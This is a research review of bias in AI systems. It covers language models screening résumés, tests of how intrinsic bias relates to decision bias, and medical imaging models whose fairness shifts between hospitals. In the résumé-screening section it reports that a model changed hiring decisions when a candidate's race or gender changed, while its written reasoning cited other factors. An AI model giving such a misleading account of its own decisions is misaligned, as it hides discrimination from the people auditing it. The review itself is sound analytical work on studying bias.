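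The correlation of 0.20 between association and decision effect adds little to this. With eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Its sign also depends on the units. The models used the scoring scale very differently, and if we replace the raw score differences with the standardised effects printed beside them, the correlation becomes about −0.19. The more useful finding is that the surname hardly affected the decisions of the models with the strongest associations.

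That may not hold in every kind of decision. Each file contained four pieces of relevant evidence, and the main instructions specified how much weight the model should give each. Without the weights, no elite advantage remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the files still contained the evidence.

Sivakumar and colleagues' results suggest that a prompted model shows much less bias when the text clearly supports one answer. When prompted, Llama 3 70B had a gender bias of 17.1 percentage points on ambiguous sentences but only 2.7 on sentences where grammar determines the answer. A Chilean surname might likewise influence a model more when the file contains little evidence or contradictory evidence.

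### Pattern and size

An invented example shows how the choice of cases can produce opposite results. Three models, A, B and C, take the same gender test and then do the same task. Positive figures indicate a male lean and negative figures a female lean. The size of a model's bias is the average of its figures for the four jobs, ignoring signs.

| | Carpenter | Lawyer | Teacher | Nurse | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
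| A, test | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.4 |
| A, task | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| B, test | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 0.3 |
| B, task | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 0.3 |
| C, test | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.2 |
| C, task | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.1 |

Within each model, the correlation between test and task across the four jobs is 1. Across the models, the bias sizes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the test and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 in the task, which gives a correlation of 0. A developer who used the test to choose between A and B would pick B and get three times as much bias in the task.

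We can write this more generally. Let *p* be the pattern across occupations, and let *s* and *t* be the sizes of a model's bias in the test and in the task:

test bias of model *m* for occupation *o* = s_m × p_o

task bias of model *m* for occupation *o* = t_m × p_o

The correlation within a model is 1 for any positive *s* and *t*, while the correlation across models depends only on how *s* relates to *t*. Sivakumar and colleagues' figures come close to fitting these equations, although real models don't follow them exactly. Sizes are in percentage points.

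| Model | Size before prompting | Size with a plain prompt | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 40B, not instruction-tuned | 30.93 | 23.81 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B, not instruction-tuned | 40.87 | 29.09 | 0.98 |

(The paper prints identical plain-prompt results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, apparently a copying mistake, so neither appears here.)

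Prompting removed more than half of Llama 3 70B's bias and almost none of the instruction-tuned Falcon's, yet the two models' correlations are nearly the same. The team also tried a stronger intervention, filling Llama 3 8B's prompt with 100 worked examples that went against stereotypes, chosen to counter its worst biases. The size of its bias fell from 36.9 before prompting to 15.1, but the correlation was still 0.91.

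The same data are much less conclusive about whether bias measured before prompting can guide the choice of model. When the prompt included three worked examples, the size of the bias in the four instruction-tuned models had a rank correlation of only 0.4 with its size before prompting. Llama 3 70B was the least biased both times, but Llama 3 8B went from most biased to second least. Four models are far too few to settle the question.

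Judging a remedy by the correlation can also mislead. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several prompts meant to reduce bias. One method, which asks the question with neutral placeholders and then again with the original words, reduced the size of Llama 3 70B's bias from 9.88 to 5.98 but left the correlation at 0.88. Another prompt, which asserts the reverse of the usual stereotypes, changed the correlation to −0.80 and raised the size of the bias to 28.96, because the model now favoured the opposite gender for most jobs. The team classes a correlation as strong or moderate by its magnitude, so both methods count as failing to break strong transfer, even though the first reduced the bias by about 40% and the second almost tripled it.

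Lum and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. For the three Llama-2 models, they also correlated the standard test with the realistic tasks across the 40 occupations. The table shows their results for skew, the score closest to selection bias, first with one wording of each prompt and then averaged over ten wordings.

| Model | Wordings | Bedtime stories | User personas | Language exercises |
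|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | One | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2 7B | Ten | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 13B | One | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 13B | Ten | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 70B | One | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2 70B | Ten | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Lum and colleagues say their 108 correlations across occupations tend to be close to zero. The nine here are not close to zero, and with ten wordings all are positive and statistically significant for 40 occupations. The test and the texts give similar results at the extremes, such as male construction workers and female receptionists, but the test places lawyers and bakers relatively further towards men. A developer could reasonably use the test to decide which occupations to look at first, but not which model to buy.

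The correlations are still well below 0.94, probably in part because writing a story differs more from the test than answering a multiple-choice question about the same sentence does. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison between them is rough.

With ten wordings, the stereotype score's correlations across occupations are between 0.67 and 0.89 for personas and language exercises, but between −0.20 and −0.65 for bedtime stories. The way the score is calculated may explain the negative correlations. If a model's output leans male overall, mostly male jobs get high stereotype scores and mostly female jobs get low ones, and the reverse happens if it leans female. So the correlation can be negative just because the test leans one way and the stories lean the other, even if both make carpenters more male than nurses.

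Comparing models is especially hard if they share biases. *StereoTales* (2026) examined open-ended writing by 23 models and found that the models largely shared the same stereotypes. For example, all 23 linked non-binary people with the arts and creative industries. The number of harmful associations did not differ detectably between large and small models. Occupations, however, differ widely within each model.

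### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error also lowers correlations, even when the real relationship is strong. The reliability of a score can be expressed as the share of its variation that comes from real differences between cases rather than from noise. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, then on average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of early score × reliability of later score)

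If the true correlation is 0.8 and each score has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. The early score would then seem to explain 16% of the variation in the later one, when the true figure is 64%. Averaging ten measurements of each score would raise the reliability of both to about 0.91 and the observed correlation to 0.73.

When Lum and colleagues averaged results over ten wordings, eight of the nine correlations for skew rose. The largest increase was from 0.05 to 0.33, for personas written by Llama-2 70B. Changes in wording affected the standard test more than the realistic tasks. The standard test has no sampling error, because researchers read the probabilities directly from the model, but its result still depends on the opening they choose.

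Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the correlations for skew were still below 0.6 after averaging. Lum and colleagues also paired a single wording on one side with the average of ten on the other. If averaging only removed noise, these correlations should fall between those in the table, but most are lower and many are negative. They do not explain why, so the gains from averaging are hard to interpret.

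Generating more stories would do little to improve the comparison between models. With 30 texts per occupation, the standard error of one occupation's skew can be as large as 0.18, but the standard error of the average over 40 occupations is at most about 0.03. The small number of models and the effect of prompt wording limit the comparison more.

In the Chilean surname study, noise makes the correlation almost impossible to interpret. If the true effects on decisions are all close to zero, most of the variation between the measured effects is error, which no association score could predict. The study's plan included repeated runs to check how stable the results were, but only if total spending stayed below $6.75. Spending had already reached $7.10, so the repeats never took place. Without them, the reliabilities in the formula can't be estimated.

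The correction helps a researcher judge whether two kinds of bias are related. It does not help a developer predict one kind from a single noisy test of the other, because the accuracy of that prediction depends on the observed correlation.

### Changing intrinsic bias and measuring decisions

Even a high and reliable correlation does not show what will happen if a developer lowers the early score. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend making pretrained models fairer, and they tested this on Mistral 7B by replacing the outputs of its ten most biased attention heads with average values. Attention heads are the parts of a model that control which other words it draws on. The size of the bias before prompting fell from 34.1 to 27.0, but they did not report whether the prompted model's bias also fell.

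Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, lowered intrinsic bias and then measured decisions. This is the first version of *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, the study that trained models to treat "women" and "men" more equally in answers about money. The figures here come from the revision. The method, called unlearning, makes the stereotypical answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely. The team also penalised any remaining difference between the two:

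gap penalty = average of (P(stereotypical answer) − P(opposite answer))²

Without this penalty, training could overshoot. Gemma-2 originally gave the stereotypical answer a probability of 81% relative to the opposite answer. Standard unlearning reduced this to zero, while unlearning with the penalty reduced it to 45%.

The table compares the original and the altered models. The intrinsic gap is the difference in probability between the two answers. The selection gap is the difference between women and men in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome, measured after fine-tuning for the employment, income and credit tasks.

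| | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic gap | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.418 → 0.029 |
| Selection gap, employment (points) | 5.1 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Selection gap, income (points) | 30.8 → 30.3 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| Selection gap, credit (points) | 5.0 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 7.8 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

Eight of the nine selection gaps shrank, and so did eight of the nine gaps in error rates. If unlearning had no effect and the nine results were independent, at least eight of the nine gaps would shrink about 2% of the time. The results come from three models tested on the same three datasets, so they are not fully independent, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

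The changes in the income and employment results are also small. Unlearning removed between 85% and 93% of the intrinsic gap, but the selection gap for income fell by only about one point, from more than 30. As in earlier fine-tuning experiments, the models probably learned much of the difference between women and men from the task's own data. The credit results changed more, in both directions, but that dataset has only 1,000 people.

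The first version of the study reports reducing the selection gap by up to 82%. In the revised results, unlearning alone reduced it by at most about half. The reduction was larger only where the team combined unlearning with another method or replaced it with one, such as training on a second copy of each record with the gender switched.

Unlike a correlation, this kind of experiment can rule out a shared cause, such as similar stereotypes in the two sets of training data. The records and the fine-tuning procedure stayed the same, so such a cause can't explain a consistent difference between the original and altered models. The experiment also measures how much the later bias changes when the early one falls. In the income task, the later bias changed very little, which a high correlation across occupations could easily have hidden.

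It is less clear that the fall in intrinsic bias caused the change in decisions. Unlearning adjusted all of the model's weights using questions about gender and money, which may have changed how the model used gender in financial decisions in ways the intrinsic score doesn't capture. Training a comparison model in the same way on unrelated questions would help separate these explanations. So would unlearning at several strengths, to see whether the decisions change in step with the score. Arzaghi and colleagues say they have not established a direct or monotonic relationship between the two.

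The four teams also measured decisions made by fine-tuned models or separate classifiers. None of them lowered a model's intrinsic bias and then measured the decisions it made from a prompt alone.

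## Language models screening job applicants: simple tests and realistic prompts

Researchers test a prompted model's hiring decisions with a method that economists developed to test human employers. The economists send employers applications with identical qualifications but different names, and compare how often each name gets a reply. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points (recounted in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

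With a model, researchers submit each résumé several times and change only a name, to signal race and gender, or a graduation year, to signal age. They then compare callback rates:

callback gap = share of résumés accepted with one cue − share of the same résumés accepted with the other

Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 résumés under a Black name and 52 of the same résumés under a White name, a gap of 8 percentage points. If it accepts 50 of them under both names, the gap comes from 12 résumés, 10 accepted only under the Black name and 2 only under the White name. If the name had no effect, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

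These tests are simulations. The researchers record a model's answers, but no employer acts on them, so no real applicant gains or loses an interview.

### Adding a company to the prompt

Earlier tests had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate could remedy its bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this still works when the prompt more closely resembles one an employer would write. They took up to 120 real résumés of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity.

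The simple prompts followed the design of the earlier tests. The realistic ones added a company's name and text from its careers page, and some also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The table covers models that answered only yes or no, and its figures are averages over the four instructions. A positive gap means the models favoured Black candidates over White ones.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt (points) | Race gap with Meta's details (points) | Share of candidates accepted |
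|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% → 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% → 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% → 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% → 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% → 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% → 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% → 80% |

In the simple test, every race gap was below 2 points. Gender gaps were also small, except for GPT-4o's gap of 3.8 points in favour of women. Adding only Meta's details to the prompt brought bias back. The largest gap under any single instruction was 15 points. It occurred when Mistral was told to check its hidden assumptions and accepted 36% of the White versions and 51% of the Black ones.

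The simple test was not useful for predicting which models would change most. Gemma-3 12B favoured White candidates very slightly in the simple test but then had the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. All the published runs include an instruction against bias, so they don't show how much the instructions contributed to the low figures.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the effect of Meta's details. The race gap was then close to zero for Gemini and under 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still nearly 4 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also included a top 10% requirement, the gaps rose again, to between 4.6 and 7.8 points.

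Karvonen and Marks call these interactions unpredictable, but acceptance rates may partly explain them. A model that accepts 95% of candidates has few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. With Meta's details, all seven models accepted fewer candidates, and the two whose acceptance rates fell furthest developed the largest gaps. Asking for reasoning kept acceptance above 70%, and the demand for selectivity lowered it again. Acceptance rates can't fully explain the gaps, because GPT-4o had a larger race gap with Meta's details and reasoning than in the simple test, although it accepted slightly more candidates. An auditor would still benefit from testing a model at the acceptance rate the employer plans to use.

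A gap in percentage points is also harder to interpret when acceptance rates are low. Under one selective prompt, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of White versions and 12.6% of Black ones. The gap is only 6.3 points, but White candidates were half as likely as Black candidates to get an interview.

### Which groups the models favoured

Whenever realistic details produced a clear average gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it, so the cause is still unknown.

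Other tests give different results. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by an average of 1% to 2.8%. Names and pronouns explain only part of this gap, because the male versions also used words such as "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". When the wording was otherwise identical, a male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

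A model could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less, so a test of interview decisions can't replace a test of salary suggestions, even with the same model and résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a widespread tendency for models to score women higher, but also an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it assessed candidates. The direction of bias may depend on how the employer frames the task.

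### Résumés without names

A résumé can hint at a person's background even without a name. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Four open models favoured the candidates from the historically Black universities by 2 to 8 points on average.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested subtler clues in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages and gender from the activities and hobbies, both with high accuracy.

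The team then had 18 models choose between each version and the original, and score every résumé from 1 to 100. Chinese men most often came first. Indian candidates did worst in the direct choices, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. The best and worst groups differed by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points, both in how often they won a direct choice and in how often they got the top score for a job.

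Some of the clues could be relevant to a job. A recruiter might reasonably value robotics club membership, which Tan and colleagues used as a male marker. But when they changed only the languages, for jobs that required no particular language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce bias. In Singapore, it slightly widened the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model. Explanations also do not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted "Tamika Williams", for example, for her long experience and leadership, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for an outdated format and a lack of experience in modern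 technology companies.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. Inside a language model, each layer represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations. They ran short invented scenarios through a model and compared its average activations for, say, Black and White people. The difference between the two averages, after scaling, gives a direction *u* that tracks race. They then changed the activations while the model read a résumé:

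v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the original activation (a list of numbers), v·u is its position along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages lie at 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every activation to 1 along that direction without changing the other directions. They did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

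The edit reduced the average race gap with Meta's details to below 1 point in all four open models tested. Mistral's gap went from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of White ones. But some larger gaps nearly cancel out in the averages. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another.

The two larger side effects were in Gemma-3 12B. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, compared with about 1 point or less for the other models. It also accepted 67% of candidates when the prompt included Meta's details, up from 53%, so an employer would have to recheck its cut-off.

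Unlike the earlier studies of bias transfer, this experiment changes a model internally and then measures the decisions it makes from a prompt. It is good evidence that the model's representation of race and gender contributes to the gap. The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to the résumés, yet removing it also shrank the gap between graduates of different universities.

An intrinsic measure might not have predicted the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked for one by counting the features linked to race or gender that influenced a model's decision in the simple test. Models with more such features seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

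### Base models and post-training

Models can also be tested early, before post-training. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten developers. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview. The team changed one applicant's name and graduation year to produce eight combinations of race, gender and age (under 35 or over 45).

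The tests covered 76 occupations, with ten pairs of applicants for each. Each pair had eight versions, with 20 trials per version, for a total of 121,600 calls to each model. The altered applicant came first in half the trials, because models can favour whichever option comes first. A regression then separated the effects of race, gender and age from the effect of how well each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy.

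Base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened this gap by 3.6 points. Eight of the ten models shifted towards younger applicants, and the largest change was in Granite 4, where the gap grew from zero to 10 points. Post-training also shifted choices slightly towards Black applicants and women, but a few unusual models account for most of that shift.

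For one model family, Olmo, the developer has released versions from several stages of post-training.

| Stage | Effect of being older (points) | Weight on matching skills |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 | 1.30 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, on example answers | −10.1 | 1.94 |
| After training on preferences between pairs of answers | −9.4 | 2.27 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | −9.3 | 2.38 |

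The age gap almost doubled during supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed. The weight on skills also increased most at this stage, so the training that made the model attend more to qualifications may also have made it less fair to older applicants. We can't tell from one model family whether this is general. The age gap may also reflect something other than age bias, because a graduation date 20 years earlier beside the same job title could suggest a slower career.

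Bias in the base model was a poor predictor of bias in the finished one. Calculated from the rounded estimates for the ten models, the correlation is about 0.4 for age, 0.35 for gender and 0.2 for race, all below the roughly 0.63 needed for statistical significance with ten models. A developer who tested only the base version of Granite 4 would have found no age bias.

### Applicants rejected by every model

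Bone and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happens when many employers use similar models. If one employer rejects an applicant, they can usually try another, but this helps less if the next employer's model favors the same kinds of applicants. Systemic exclusion means that every employer, or every model, rejects the same person.

Testing models one at a time can miss it completely. In this invented example, three models each assess four younger and four older applicants.

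| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Younger 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Younger 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Younger 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Older 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Older 4 | No | No | No | Yes |

Each model accepts half of the younger applicants and half of the older ones, so an auditor checking each model separately would find no gap in acceptance rates. But every younger applicant gets at least one interview, while two of the four older applicants get none.

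Bone and colleagues used a slightly looser definition, counting an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the trials. If the models' preferences were random and independent, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained models. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for post-trained models. Among post-trained models, it averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

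Most of the overall rise came from models agreeing more about qualifications, and some of those applicants may have been weak candidates for the job. The evidence of bias is in the differences between groups, which came mainly from age. But agreement between models doesn't prove that their judgments are right. The measure of qualifications here was how closely a profile's wording matched the vacancy's. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman and Shen, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés built so that one candidate was clearly better qualified, and many models did not consistently pick that candidate.

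The level of exclusion also depends heavily on the format. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1% in every group for base models and between 47% and 55% for post-trained ones. Older applicants again did worse, but the level varies too much between formats for 17.3% to serve as a forecast for the labour market.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also objects that a person whom one firm rejects may be another firm's best available candidate, even if all firms rank applicants identically. The first firm hires its favourite, and the next has to choose from those who remain. This argument holds when firms have to fill their posts from a limited pool. It is weaker when a model applies a fixed cut-off and nobody looks at the applicants below it.

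*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms choosing among language models. Some exclusion occurred even when firms used different models, but much more occurred when they all used the same one. By comparison, exclusion was only somewhat higher when firms all picked models from one company, or all picked the newest, than when they picked at random.

### Simulated applicants and observed screening

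Morla and colleagues, who created the AgentFairBench test, note that names may signal social class as well as race or gender, and that some names may be more familiar than others. Two models they asked classified the Hispanic names as foreign-born at least 70% of the time. The test's 24 hiring profiles are invented rather than sampled from real applicants, and give no ages. The design would usually detect a large effect but would miss a moderate one about a third of the time. They describe the test as "a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit".

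They also explain how randomness can look like bias. A model may score the same résumé differently each time, so researchers need to know how much difference to expect by chance. An early draft of their paper compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for bias. But even if the groups are treated identically, the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. Chance also inflates the gap that Tan and colleagues measured between the best and worst of eight groups. Chance doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' main finding well, though, because the 18 models tended to rank the groups in a similar order.

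Evidence from actual screening is much rarer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models scored how applicants played a set of online games. They were not language models and didn't read résumés. Employers usually rejected applicants the models did not recommend, although recruiters could decide otherwise.

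Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. But in the experiment with 83,000 applications to human employers, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. This difference supports the concern about shared algorithms, though it can't confirm the rates Bone and colleagues found for language models.

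The pymetrics data also show how pooling results across positions can hide a problem. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by the company's researchers had found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment law. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that in about one in ten, Black applicants' selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap was statistically significant.

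## Chest X-ray models: fairness at the training hospital and elsewhere

The pymetrics models recommended candidates from different groups at more even rates for some positions than for others, and the fairness of medical models varies similarly between hospitals. Developers usually test a model on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. A fair result there may not hold at the hospital that buys the model.

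In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a public set of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). For each combination of task and grouping, the team used six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then tested the models on public chest X-ray sets from Stanford in California, Bethesda in Maryland (two sets), Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam.

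### Choosing which error to compare

Three of the tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Missing a condition is the more dangerous mistake in a screening tool, so Yang and colleagues compared false negative rates for these tasks. In the fourth task, called "No Finding", a positive prediction means that the X-ray looks healthy. The more dangerous mistake is therefore a false positive, where the model labels an ill patient as healthy. In all four tasks, the fairness gap is a difference in underdiagnosis between groups.

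These error rates depend on the labels. A program extracted the Boston labels from radiologists' written reports, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the same images. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, the gap in error rates won't reveal it, just as recorded costs could not reveal the fault in the hospital health score.

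The team measured overall accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Results in Boston

With standard training, the models had large gaps in Boston, especially between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. This age gap reached 30 percentage points in one task and was 20 points for enlarged hearts.

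Several training methods closed the gap for enlarged hearts while keeping a similar AUROC. One gives extra weight to whichever group has the worst results. Another adds a critic, like the one Wang and colleagues used with photographs, to remove information about the patient's group.

In the "No Finding" task, models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, so the same score was less likely to mean the same risk in both groups. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. A developer who checked only error rates and AUROC would have missed this tradeoff.

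### Results at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested whether these results carried over by merging the five outside datasets and correlating the models' Boston results with their results on the merged data, separately for each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. For AUROC, the correlation was high in all 16, so the most accurate models in Boston were usually among the most accurate elsewhere.

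The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap at the other sites was at least 0.5 in eight of the 16 combinations of condition and patient grouping, positive but below 0.5 in three, and negative in five. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, it was 0.98, so a developer could have picked the fairest model for the other sites using Boston data alone. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston would have tended to produce a larger gap elsewhere.

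An accurate model can also be unfair. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a chest X-ray model that matched or beat radiologists on three findings but, compared with them, showed substantial disparities in underdiagnosis between demographic groups.

Two features of the design limit what the 16 correlations can show. Of the five outside sets, only Stanford's records race, so the eight correlations that involve race use data from only one outside site. The merged set combines very different hospitals. Patients over 80 make up 22.6% of the Alicante set but only 0.9% of one Bethesda set, so an age gap in the merged data partly reflects differences between hospitals.

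A single model shows more directly what can happen. Yang and colleagues trained it on the Stanford images to recognise healthy X-rays and then tested it in Boston. At Stanford, its false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, it wrongly called ill women healthy 3.2 points more often than ill men. To explain such changes, they split the new gap into three parts:

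gap at new site = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

The error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. (These figures give a new gap of 3.0 points instead of 3.2, probably because of rounding.) A fairness test at Stanford could not have detected this change, because it measures only the model's error rates there. When the study came out, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such models on outside data.

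### Types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes shifts in who the patients are, in the inputs and in the labels. A shift in labels can mean that a disease is more common or that doctors record it differently. The table separates these two cases and uses figures from the X-ray datasets where possible.

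| What changes | Example | Effect on a fixed model's false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, meaning how common the disease is | Fluid around the lungs appears in 20.0% of Boston images and 5.9% of Alicante images | None by itself, if patients with the disease look the same on the X-rays |
| Patient mix | 15.1% of the Boston set is over 80, against 0.9% of one Bethesda set | Can change the gap between women and men if, for example, the women are now older |
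| Images | 64.5% of Boston images are frontal views, against 100% in Bethesda | Can rise or fall by different amounts in each group |
| Recording of labels | A program reads reports in one language less accurately than in another | The measured rates change even if the predictions don't |

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the language example and another in which patients in different places are scanned at different stages of a disease because referral policies differ. An invented example shows how a difference in stage can reverse a gap between women and men. A fixed model misses 40% of early cases and 10% of advanced cases in both women and men. Each hospital has 100 women and 100 men with the disease.

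| | Women | Men | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, early and advanced cases | 20 and 80 | 60 and 40 | |
| Hospital 1, cases missed | 8 + 8 = 16% | 24 + 4 = 28% | −12 points |
| Hospital 2, early and advanced cases | 60 and 40 | 40 and 60 | |
| Hospital 2, cases missed | 24 + 4 = 28% | 16 + 6 = 22% | +6 points |

The same model misses more men at the first hospital and more women at the second. If the developer lowers the cut-off for men to close the gap at the first hospital, the model will miss fewer men at both, and the gap against women at the second will grow beyond 6 points. The bias in Amsterdam's welfare screening model also reversed direction in a live pilot.

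If the second hospital had twice as many ill women, with the same mix of stages, the model would still miss 28% of them. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the error-rate gap carries over if, among people in the same group with the same true outcome, the inputs have the same distribution at both sites. This condition holds when the sites differ only in prevalence.

A model's fairness gap may change if a hospital changes the cut-off. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, which depends on prevalence. A hospital without its own labelled X-rays could not do this, so its gaps might differ from the ones they measured.

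Several kinds of shift usually occur together. Yang and colleagues found that disease prevalence and the images differed significantly between the sites. When they balanced test sets so that disease was equally common in every group, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

Schrouff and colleagues found their three types of shift when they moved a model for skin conditions from 17 American sites to Colombia: the patients there were older, some conditions were more common, and the photographs differed. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points.

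They also trained a model on general intensive care patients to predict who would stay more than three days, and tested it on heart patients in the same Boston hospital. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places. But the model performed poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in general intensive care, while in the heart units they were among the groups for whom it performed best. An auditor who compared only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

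### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used data from 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 American hospitals. They trained a simple model at each of the ten largest hospitals to predict which patients would die in the hospital, using age, 12 physiological measurements and whether the stay was for planned surgery. They then tested each model at the other nine.

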